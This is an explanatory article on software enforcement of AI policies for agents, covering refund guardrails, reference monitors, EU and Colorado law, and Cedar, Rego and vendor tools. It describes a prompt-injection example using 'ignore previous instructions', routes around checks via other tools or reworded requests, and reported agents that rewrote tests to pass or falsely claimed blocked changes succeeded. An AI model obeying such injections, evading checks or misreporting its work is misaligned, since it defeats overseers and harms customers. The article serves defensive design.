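# Programmatic policy enforcement for high-risk AI uses in organisations

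## What programmatic policy enforcement is

Programmatic policy enforcement is the use of software to apply an organisation's AI policy, which states what its AI systems may, must or must not do. A program checks what an AI system receives, writes, proposes to do or has already decided, and then allows it, blocks it, changes it or sends it to a person. *Enforce Policies Programmatically to Overcome the Latency Tax* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives a vendor's definition: "turning governance policies into machine-readable rules that execute automatically". The practice matters most for agents, AI models that pursue a task over several steps by calling software tools, because their errors can result in mistaken payments or deleted records.

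An airline might have a policy that forbids refunds for flights the customer has already flown. It writes this policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and connects the model to its booking system. To refund a ticket, the model issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. In this case, the function cancels the ticket and returns the money. It accepts any well-formed request without checking whether the plane has left.

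*τ²-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, including airline passengers, under a written policy. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's airline agent can cancel a flight that has already flown, because the rule against this appears only in the prompt and the booking tools do not enforce it.

### One policy, applied three ways

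The airline can train or instruct the model to follow the policy, have a program check each refund, or have an employee approve each one.

Relying on the model to follow the policy needs no new software, but the model will sometimes break it. Hong and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks with the full policy in the prompt. GPT-4o broke at least one requirement that a program could have checked in 52% of tasks. The newer GPT-5 did so in 20%, and the researchers could not classify another 10%. When they put programmatic checks around the tools, violations of those requirements fell to zero, but this was guaranteed because the same checks define a violation and prevent it. The more informative result is that the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them (70% against 68% for GPT-5, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

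Newer models still have this problem. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 41 business tasks to 19 current models in a simulated company and found a violation in 40% of the runs that produced an answer. The best four models had violations in 22% to 24% of theirs. These figures are not comparable with the airline ones because every task contained something that could lead the agent into misconduct, most prompts gave no safety instructions, and the count includes false statements that no check on refunds would catch.

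*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports 6,743 trials in which agents recommended vendors that lacked a required certification. In 96% of them, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation it violated. The problem therefore doesn't seem to be that models overlook the rule, so repeating the instruction more forcefully may do little.

Instructions in a prompt are also open to attack through prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system follow that person's instructions. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) gives an example in which a customer with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $10,000. Saboo and Dong call a line in the system prompt against excessive refunds a "soft constraint". The model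 reads both that line and the attacker's text, and either can influence what it does.

A program can instead check each refund. Before the refund function runs, the program finds the ticket in the booking records and refuses the refund if any leg has departed. The customer's wording doesn't affect the result. But the program would also refuse a refund when the plane turned back after an hour and landed where it started, unless someone wrote that exception into the rule. An employee might notice the problem, but employee approval takes time and adds wage costs for every refund, and it helps only to the extent that the employee examines the case.

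The airline can use more than one method. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates authority to an agent in advance under stated conditions, from an approval, in which a user or reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation. A program can enforce the grant's conditions and request approval for operations the grant doesn't cover.

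### How a program holds an action

A guardrail is any check outside an AI model that can stop or change what the model does. The refund check is a guardrail with two parts. The enforcement point is the place in the software that holds the proposed refund until there is a verdict. The policy engine is the program that receives the proposal with its context and returns that verdict under the airline's rules. A rule is a policy requirement written so that a program can decide whether it is met.

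In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a monitor at the enforcement point describes the type, arguments and surrounding context of each action the agent attempts, then queries the policy engine. The monitor releases the action to the tool only if the engine allows it. Otherwise, the agent gets a message back. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle as intercept, evaluate and commit. The monitor suspends the call, works out what state it would produce, and lets it run only if that state breaks no rule.

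The message sent back to the agent matters. After reading through their agents' runs, Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a reason lets the agent try a permitted alternative, whereas an unchecked agent would have finished with the wrong result.

Parwani (2026), in *From Guardrails to Governance*, notes that traditional enterprise applications cannot execute privileged actions without passing access and policy checks, and argues for holding agents to the same standard. Policy-as-code is the practice of keeping policy rules in files that engineers test and revise like other code. It came from cloud infrastructure and access control, as did the rule systems Cedar and Open Policy Agent.

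### Deterministic checks and classifiers

A deterministic check, such as looking up a departure time, uses no AI model and always gives the same result for the same facts. A classifier is a trained model that estimates whether a text or action breaks a policy, and it can be wrong. A language model used to assess whether a refund seems proper, based on the conversation, is a classifier in this sense.

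The refund check is also easier to verify than a classifier. It has only a few branches, and a reader can go through them and confirm that no request for a flown ticket passes. An engineer could freeze a classifier so that identical text always received an identical score, but nobody could work out its verdict on every text that a customer might write. Developers estimate its error rate from examples, and the estimate holds only for inputs that resemble them. This is why Hong and colleagues hold that trained models can make a forbidden action less likely but only deductive checks can rule it out.

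The gap grows when someone keeps trying, because rewording a request can get it past a classifier but makes no difference to the departure lookup. If a classifier misses one improper request in a hundred, and each rewording has an independent chance of getting through, a customer who tries a hundred rewordings has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

But the guarantee covers only the rule as written, so a deterministic check with a bad rule repeats the same errors every time. Saboo and Dong's demonstration code shows this. To stop refunds above the $149 order total, the code blocks any update to the orders table that lacks the characters "149.00". The agent in their scenario deducts a restocking charge, so an ordinary refund of $134.10 would fail the check even though the policy permits it, which is called a false block. An update that set the refund to 10000.00 and mentioned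 149.00 in some other field would pass. A production rule would have to compare the refund with the total on the order record.

A program cannot check some policies just by looking up a fact. For example, the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* tells the agent not to give "subjective recommendations", and a classifier or a person has to read a sentence to decide whether it is one. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes both a deterministic layer and a model-based one, because fixed rules lack context and models can be deceived. It uses "policy engine" only for the deterministic layer, but UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a "semantic policy engine" that compares tool calls with the user's intent and with plain-language rules. A buyer who needs an action ruled out should therefore ask whether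 fixed rules or a model makes the decision.

### Where a check can sit

Suppose a customer writes that yesterday's flight was miserable and asks for a refund. A policy check can run at four points: the input, the tool call, the output, and the record of many decisions.

At the input stage, a program checks the message before it reaches the model. The sample gateway from Saboo and Dong searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for credit card numbers. This customer's message contains neither, so the gateway lets it through. That is correct because asking for a refund breaks no policy. The check runs before the agent acts, so it cannot cover what the agent does about the request.

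The model generates a tool call for the refund. The enforcement point holds the call while the policy engine checks the booking record, then blocks it because the flight has departed. This is the only point where the program evaluates a proposed action. Parwani likewise distinguishes this kind of check from conversation filters, which evaluate language, and notes that a harmless conversation does not authorise an operation.

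The agent now writes its reply, and a check on the output can remove a card number or a confidential note. The check may also need to compare the reply with what happened. The most common violation that Sadon and colleagues found, in 290 runs, was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, their gateway blocked a change and the model then told the customer or a colleague that the change had gone through. An airline that blocks the refund but doesn't check the reply could still promise the customer the money. One remedy described by Hong and colleagues is to have a program, instead of the model, write the summary of a cancellation from a fixed template.

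Weeks later, another program can check the record of all refund decisions for patterns that break the policy even though no single decision does. Hutchinson's example is a credit or hiring system whose performance diverges between demographic groups, which should trigger a notice to the system's owner. Checking the record can also find violations that got past earlier checks. Saboo and Dong have the agent attach a cryptographic signature to each refund entry so that a later scan exposes any altered entry, although the money may have gone by then.

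### What the verdict can be

| Verdict | What happens | In the airline case |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action runs unchanged | A permitted refund for a flight next month |
| Block | The action never runs, and the agent gets a reason | A refund for a flown flight |
| Redact | The program removes part of a text and releases the rest | A card number disappears from a reply |
| Escalate | The action waits while a person decides | A refund after a flight that turned back |
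| Log only | The action runs, and the program records it for study | A new rule on trial |

One rule can produce several of these. Díaz and colleagues describe a spending limit under which the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500.

Confirmation by the user differs from escalation to the organisation's staff. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking, and to transfer requests outside its scope to a human agent. The customer's confirmation protects the customer from the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the airline, because a customer who wants an improper refund will confirm it.

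*Kairos* (2026) adds the option of holding an action's effect in a staging area and releasing it later. This is useful when the monitor cannot yet determine whether the action is legitimate, and deciding immediately would risk blocking legitimate work or allowing an attack. If the monitor later refuses the action, it must notify the agent, which might otherwise continue as if the action had taken effect.

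### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Locked rooms and protected lines could keep outsiders away, but could not protect against a legitimate user who wrote a hostile program. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list amounts to a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

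Anderson attached three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that its subject can alter is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works in all cases.

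On a Honeywell system of the time, for example, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

In an AI deployment, the model takes the place of the untrusted program. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) applies the three requirements to agent defences and concludes that rules in a system prompt meet none of them. The model may not follow the rules, planted text in the same input can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify.

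A check outside the model is necessary, but it covers only the path it sits on. In tests on coding agents, Li and colleagues found that an agent could use one tool to complete an action that another tool had refused. If the airline's agent can also issue vouchers, run database commands or hand the task to a second agent, a check on the refund function alone leaves those routes open. Similarly, *Kairos* notes that monitors at the tool layer detect only the actions that an agent declares. Zhou and Zhang recommend that designers trace each action to the boundary where they can control its effects, since one action may set off others in several systems. For the flown-flight rule, that boundary is probably the booking and payment system, because every route to the money ends there.

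Resistance to tampering means that the agent cannot edit the rules, the engine's settings or the records that the engine consults. This requirement is also a reason not to use a model as the monitor, because the model would read text that the agent controls. Verifiability is the hardest of the three requirements to meet. Li and colleagues assessed seven kinds of external defence and rated all of them as non-bypassable and tamper-proof on the paths they cover, but rated four as only partly verifiable.

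Anderson also stated that the monitor assumes, among other things, that every user has been positively identified. The airline checks that Hong and colleagues built rely on a similar assumption. Their cancellation tool compares the ticket's owner with a user identifier that the model fills in. This catches an agent that has mixed up two customers, but someone else could trick the model into supplying the owner's identifier, so it is safer to take the identifier from the customer's login.

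## Which AI uses are high-risk, and when that justifies automatic enforcement

"High-risk" has a legal meaning and a practical one, and they cover different uses. The European Union's AI Act classes a tool that ranks job applicants as high-risk, but not an airline's refund agent, however much money the agent can pay out in an hour. An organisation deciding where to put programmatic checks needs both meanings, because the law sets some of its duties and the practical risk reflects how much damage a failure would do. But even a very high risk doesn't justify enforcing a rule automatically unless a program can determine from the data available to it whether an action breaks that rule.

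### How the EU AI Act classifies a use

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two routes to high-risk status. The product route covers an AI system that is itself a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product must pass an assessment by an outside body. The use route covers any system whose intended use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or produces credit scores that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

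In its hiring examples, the European Commission's *Employment* classifies a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decision. A tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV is not high-risk, since the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

Some uses within Annex III are exempt under Article 6(3). To qualify, the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and it must meet one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The Commission's examples include a system that looks up an applicant's bar membership in the official registry and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and one that schedules interviews.

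The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in its guidance *High risk AI systems* that the exemption never covers a listed system that profiles individuals. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics. A background-check tool that combines employment history, finances and online activity into a risk score is therefore high-risk, even if a caseworker formally reviews each file.

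### What deployers must do

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own recruiters is both. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists requirements for the system itself, including a risk management process that runs throughout its life, training data that meets quality criteria, and technical documentation prepared before it goes on sale.

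The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lighter duties of deployers. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and anyone who uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell those people.

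Article 26 calls for "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that systems are used according to their instructions. It doesn't prescribe a policy engine, but one could implement some of these measures. If the instructions limit a CV tool to certain kinds of job, a program can block its use for other vacancies. It can also hold a decision until the record shows that the applicant received notice. It could confirm that the assigned overseer has completed a course, but not that the overseer is competent.

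### When the EU rules apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement includes the deployer duties in Article 26, but most of the Act has applied since August 2026.

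According to the regulation, the delay occurred because both the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so a company could buy a new copy of an existing CV-ranking tool in 2028 and still fall outside the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Official Journal text is a more reliable source for these dates than regulators' pages, which can be out of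 date. AKOS, for example, gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems.

### Medical devices and banks

A manufacturer whose medical device contains a high-risk AI system follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, and the assessor checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The European Union also narrowed what counts as a safety component, so an AI feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to operate doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone's health. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit duplicate requirements.

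This kind of approval concerns the design of a product. A hospital still has to decide which patients' records an approved system may open and whether it may change a prescription without a doctor's signature. These decisions concern individual actions, some of which a policy engine can check while the system is in use.

Under Article 26, a bank or other financial institution meets the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. It keeps the system's logs with the documents those rules already require. It must still assign human oversight and tell loan applicants about the system.

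### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending challenge by x.AI could delay it. The new law drops the "high-risk" category and instead covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision". The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines this as a decision about access to, eligibility for or pay related to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services.

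Deployers in Colorado no longer have a general duty of care or have to carry out annual impact assessments. They must tell people when they are dealing with a system the law covers. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. That person can ask to see and correct the personal data involved, and can request "meaningful human review". Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030 the attorney general must first give 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem, where a fix is possible.

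These duties suit programmatic enforcement better than a duty of care would. A program can start a 30-day timer when it records an adverse decision, and can block a reconsideration that uses the old data after the applicant has corrected it. But a timestamp doesn't show whether a review was meaningful, because that depends on what the reviewer did with the file.

### What makes a use risky in practice

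No legal list covers every AI use that could badly hurt an organisation or its customers. An agent with access to a company's main database may not be on any list, yet one wrong command could destroy years of records. Five features help in judging a use's practical risk: how severe an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, how fast and how often the system acts, whether hostile people can reach it, and whether those affected can contest the result.

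The best evidence on reversibility comes from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Among cases where the report showed whether recovery was possible, 40% were wholly (23%) or partly (17%) unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These shares probably overstate how often agents' mistakes are permanent, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored. But the reports do show that permanent losses happen to ordinary users.

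Whether an action can be undone also depends partly on how the system is designed. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. Staging doesn't help with a leaked password, because the recipient has already seen it. An organisation might therefore let an agent edit files freely in staging but block it from reading credentials.

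Speed and volume matter because errors accumulate before anyone checks. If an airline's refund agent handles 20,000 refunds a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, it makes about 20 improper payments, which the airline may be able to tolerate. The same error rate would be unacceptable for deleting customer databases. Hong and colleagues argue that when a single incident involving a commercial agent can cause severe damage, the agent's average behaviour matters less than whether the organisation can rule certain actions out. The agent may also fail to report its mistakes. In 68% of the file-misuse reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

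An AI use is riskier when strangers can reach it, because they may send it hostile input. A refund agent, for example, reads messages from people who could gain money by deceiving it. An internal coding agent can also receive hostile input if it reads web pages or outside code. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of the 290 reports.

People can contest a result most easily when they know about it. A customer who doesn't get a refund will usually complain, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a low machine ranking was the reason, so the employer gets little warning that the tool is wrong. A formal right of appeal doesn't guarantee that people can contest a result effectively. The European Commission describes a hypothetical ride-hailing platform where drivers can appeal against the pay an algorithm sets, but appeals rarely change anything.

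### Three incidents and the rules that might have stopped them

Three kinds of case in the collection by Zhong and colleagues show how much depends on the facts a program can read.

In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" without marking it as a literal name. On many systems that character is shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory. A rule blocking any deletion outside the project folder could have stopped this, but it would have to check the location the command actually affects. Filters that search a command's text are unreliable here, and Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in 52 reports. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command misses the same deletion written in Python.

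Another user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. A rule could have prevented this too, but only if a program had recorded which files the agent created. File ownership would not have distinguished them from the user's files, because the agent worked with the user's own privileges. Recording which files the agent created would have been easy, but someone would have had to set this up before the agent started.

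In three other reports, agents made failing tests pass by changing the tests instead of fixing the program. A rule is less useful here because it can detect that a test file changed, but not whether the change was legitimate, and programmers also change tests for good reasons, such as a new requirement. The organisation could block all edits to tests, which would also block many legitimate ones, or have a person review them.

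### Two conditions for a rule

Automatic enforcement of a rule is justified when the harm from a breach would outweigh the rule's drawbacks and a program can tell from facts it can read whether an action is a breach.

A use need not risk great harm to justify automatic enforcement. Hong and colleagues found that most of the enforceable requirements they examined needed only simple checks that used few resources, so a rule can be worthwhile even if it prevents only modest losses. High stakes strengthen the case for a rule but also call for more care with it, because its main drawback may be false blocks, which can be more serious in a high-risk use. For example, a rule that protects a patient by blocking improper changes to their allergy list could injure them if it also blocks an urgent correction.

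Whether a rule is decidable depends first on its wording. Hong and colleagues call a requirement verifiable if someone could prove, from the agent's actions, that the agent complied. They contrast the airline's ban on helping with flights already flown with an instruction not to fulfil "anything unsafe", which leaves "unsafe" undefined. A check that runs before the action also needs the relevant fact to be in a record at that moment. Such a check could not enforce "Refund only passengers whose complaint is sincere", because no record shows whether a complaint is sincere.

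Some rules are easily decidable but still bad. In another of the European Commission's hypothetical examples, a tutoring platform suspends any teacher whose performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. The Commission treats the system as high-risk because the score draws on student ratings and the suspension stops the teacher from working. A program can apply this rule without error, but that does not show that the threshold is fair or that the ratings measure good teaching.

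Organisations therefore have a stronger case for automatically enforcing rules that restrain the AI system than rules that decide against a person. Wrongly holding a rejection letter delays an applicant's answer, while wrongly rejecting the applicant may keep them from getting the job.

### Five uses

| Use | Status under the EU AI Act | A rule can decide | A rule cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
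| Refunds | Not in Annex III | Whether the amount exceeds the price paid | Whether a goodwill exception is deserved |
| Hiring screening | High-risk if the tool ranks, scores or filters people | Whether a professional licence is valid | Who would do the job best |
| Credit decisions | High-risk when the tool scores individuals' creditworthiness | Whether the loan is within a set limit | Whether this borrower will repay |
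| Changes to medical records | Depends on whether the system is part of a regulated device | Whether a clinician signed the change | Whether the diagnosis is correct |
| Changes to production systems | Usually unlisted, except for safety components of critical infrastructure | Whether a recent backup exists | Whether the change is a good idea |

Refunds are the simplest case. A single improper refund does little harm, but the volume is high and some customers will try to cheat. The important facts are already in the booking and payment records. Hong and colleagues give the example of requiring approval for refunds above $50, and note that an attack or an honest mistake can violate this requirement. The rule works the same way against both, so the airline doesn't need to tell them apart.

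Hiring screening can do serious harm to people who may never find out about it, but a rule can't make the central decision because no database records which candidate will turn out to be best. A program can check whether applicants meet an employer's minimum years of experience, but the Commission classes a sourcing tool that filters people by such criteria as high-risk. The filter may also drop a good candidate whose CV describes the experience in an unexpected way. Rules are more useful for controlling the steps around the decision. They can stop the screening tool from opening applicants' social media, and they can hold a rejection when a licence check returns "not confirmed" until someone in HR has followed it up. Checking whether the tool disadvantages one group of applicants requires looking at many decisions together.

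Credit seems better suited to rules than hiring because lenders already use many exact criteria. For example, a program can enforce a cap on debt payments as a share of income. The cap is still the lender's judgment about acceptable risk, and the result is only as accurate as the income figure. Within the cap, approval depends on a prediction about repayment that can't be confirmed yet. A rule can ensure that the lender used an approved scoring model and current data, and that a refused applicant receives an explanation on time.

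For medical records, the most promising rules control access. A program can check that the patient identifier in a proposed change matches the patient whose appointment is open, which would catch an entry in the wrong person's file. It can also require the agent to keep the old entry when adding a correction, so that staff can restore it. Restoring the old entry won't undo treatment that a doctor has already given because of an incorrect change, so changes to allergies or doses probably need a clinician's signature as well. Delay can also hurt the patient, so the hospital needs to let clinicians override the block in an emergency and keep a record of each override.

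The case for rules is strongest in production systems, the live software and databases that a business runs on. An agent can do severe damage there in seconds, and most of the relevant facts are already machine-readable. The organisation can deny the agent any permission to delete live data or backups, so that protecting them doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. For ordinary changes, a rule can require a recent backup, a second person's approval and a passing set of tests. Passing tests are some evidence that a change works, but agents have rewritten tests to make them pass, so the enforcement program should run a copy of the tests that the agent cannot edit.

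## Checking a single action before it runs

Suppose an airline lets its AI agent refund customers up to €200 if their identity has been verified, but not for flights they have already taken. A customer asks for €150, and the model issues a tool call containing a ticket number and that amount. Software must hold the call while it collects the facts the rules refer to and evaluates the rules. It then either runs the refund or sends the agent a refusal.

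### From tool call to verdict

A team can hold the call at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which forwards only those that the rules allow. A team can instead install the check as a library inside the agent's own program. This is quicker to set up, but a compromised agent might interfere with a check running in the same program.

Next, a program collects the facts. Cedar, an open-source rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides them into four parts: the principal (who is acting), the action, the resource (what the action affects) and the context (other details of the request). For the refund, these are the customer, "refund", the ticket and the amount. The tool call supplies only the ticket number and the amount. The customer's identity should come from the login. The program must check the airline's records to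 find out whether the customer has passed verification and whether the flight has left. Cedar doesn't look these things up, so the airline's engineers must write code to do so.

The engine then evaluates the rules. Cedar rules cannot contain loops or change data, which limits how long an evaluation can take. According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, developers typically get verdicts in under a millisecond, even with hundreds of rules.

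If the engine allows a refund, the refund runs with its original arguments. If the engine blocks it, the agent receives a refusal instead of the function's result. A structured refusal has fields that a program can read, such as the name of the rule and the reason "flight departed".

### Default deny and the precedence of prohibitions

Cedar has permit rules, which grant requests, and forbid rules, which refuse them. It returns Deny if any forbid rule applies to a request, and Allow if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. If no rule applies, it returns Deny, a behaviour known as default deny.

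Under default deny, if the airline connects a new voucher tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool. Staff will probably notice quickly, because something they wanted doesn't work. If the default were to allow, the agent could issue vouchers freely, and the airline might find out only from its accounts.

Because forbid rules override permit rules, one team can set limits without reading every other team's rules. The airline's finance department can forbid refunds on flown flights, and no permit rule that customer service writes later can undo this. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's engine has these properties. The proof covers how the engine combines rules, not whether the rules match the airline's policy.

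### A refund policy in Cedar

The airline's policy needs one rule of each kind:

```
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Ticket
) when {
  principal.verified && context.cents <= 20000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { resource.flown };
```

The permit rule allows a ticket refund to a customer if the customer has passed verification and the amount is at most 20,000 cents. The forbid rule doesn't specify a particular customer or ticket, so it blocks any refund where the ticket's record marks the flight as flown.

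Ana asks for a €150 refund on a flight next month. The permit rule applies because she is a verified customer and 15,000 cents is below the limit of 20,000. The flight hasn't left, so the forbid rule doesn't apply and the verdict is Allow.

Ben, also verified, asks for €150 for a flight he took yesterday. The permit rule applies to him as it did to Ana, but the forbid rule also applies to his request, so the verdict is Deny.

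Chloe is also verified and asks for €260 on a flight next month. The amount is too high for the permit rule and the flight hasn't left, so no rule applies and the verdict is again Deny.

Along with the verdict, Cedar returns a list of the rules that determined it. Ben's list contains the forbid rule and Chloe's is empty. The airline could use this difference to make Ben's refusal final and escalate Chloe's request to an employee, who may have authority to approve larger refunds. Cedar's verdict can only be Allow or Deny, so the enforcement point would have to escalate the request. It would also need to distinguish Chloe's request from those of customers who haven't passed verification, because their lists are empty too.

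A rule can differ slightly from the policy it is meant to enforce. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but its rule requires the amount to be `< 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail even though the stated limit allows it. Testing the rule with a $500 refund would reveal the mistake.

Missing data can do more harm, because Cedar skips any rule whose condition produces an error, even a rule that forbids the action. Suppose a ticket imported from a partner airline has no `flown` field. The forbid rule then produces an error and Cedar skips it. Only the permit rule remains, so Ben gets his €150. If the `verified` field were missing instead, Cedar would skip the permit rule and refuse the refund.

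Cedar's designers decided against refusing every request that triggers an error, because one faulty new rule could stop an application that had worked well with a hundred others. Cedar reports the errors, so the airline's enforcement point can refuse a refund whenever one occurs. The airline could also add `resource has flown && !resource.flown` to the permit rule, so that a refund requires a record showing that the flight hasn't left.

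### How Rego differs

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine whose rules are written in Rego. An application sends OPA a structured document of facts and asks for the value of a named result, often `allow`. Rego can do more than Cedar with lists, text and calculations, which helps when a rule has to count items or compare many records. It also leaves more to the policy author, because it denies by default only if the author writes that rule, usually as `default allow = false`, and it gives prohibitions no built-in precedence.

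Two examples in Microsoft's *OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* show how easily mistakes occur in Rego policies. One has a `deny` block for very long requests from anyone but administrators. The block has no effect, because the standard query checks only `allow` and no `allow` block refers to `deny`. The other has the comment "Block file deletion unconditionally" above a line that allows any tool except file deletion. Because Rego grants a request if any `allow` block holds, that line lets every agent use every other tool, while a separate block still lets administrators delete files.

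For refund limits and similar permissions, Cedar is probably the safer choice because it automatically gives prohibitions precedence, so policy writers can't forget to do so. An organisation that already runs OPA for its other systems may still prefer to use it here too, to keep all its rules in one place.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS made AgentCore Policy generally available on 3 March 2026. It attaches a set of Cedar rules to a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) presents the product's main benefit as letting security and compliance teams define rules without changing the agent's code. Developers can write the Cedar rules themselves or have the service draft them from plain English.

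AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets up a refund tool with a rule that permits amounts below $1,000. A test request for $500 passes and one for $2,000 fails. The rule applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of $900 would all pass unless the organisation also had a rule that depended on earlier steps.

AgentCore's rules can't use all the facts the airline example needs. The resource in a rule is the gateway, not the ticket, and AWS describes conditions that refer to the tool call's parameters and the user's login token. Neither normally shows whether a flight has left. The airline could add a `flown` parameter to the refund tool, but the model would fill it in, so the check would depend on the model being right. It would be safer to enforce the rule about departed flights in the booking system and leave the €200 limit to the gateway.

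The login token is very useful for rules about identity. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS tutorial, describes an agent that books medical appointments. One rule lets a patient read a record only if the patient number in the tool call matches the number in the login token. The gateway therefore allows a logged-in adult patient's request for their own record but denies the same patient's request for a child's record. Checking against the token avoids a weakness in the airline checks that Hong and colleagues built, where the model supplied the user's identifier.

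The tutorial also has a rule meant to restrict searches for appointment slots to between 9 am and 9 pm. It forbids searches when the hour is below 9 or above 21. At 9:30 pm the hour is still 21, so the rule allows a search it was meant to block, and nobody is likely to complain.

Teams can look for such mistakes before a rule takes effect. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a log-only setting, in which the service counts how often a trial rule would have changed the verdict on real traffic. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. But the count would also be zero if an error kept the rule from ever applying, so a team should also send requests that the rule ought to refuse. If the count is above zero, someone has to read the cases to find out which would have been false blocks.

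The same setting exists for the whole engine and overrides the settings of individual rules. If an administrator leaves the engine in LOG_ONLY mode, rules marked as active block nothing. Cedar rules can also include a classifier's confidence score, so they aren't always deterministic.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. Its policy engine, Agent OS, connects to the frameworks developers use to build agents and checks each action before it runs. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) reports that each check takes under 0.1 milliseconds, counting only rule evaluation. For agents that communicate over a network, Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* estimates 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly for checking signatures and sending messages.

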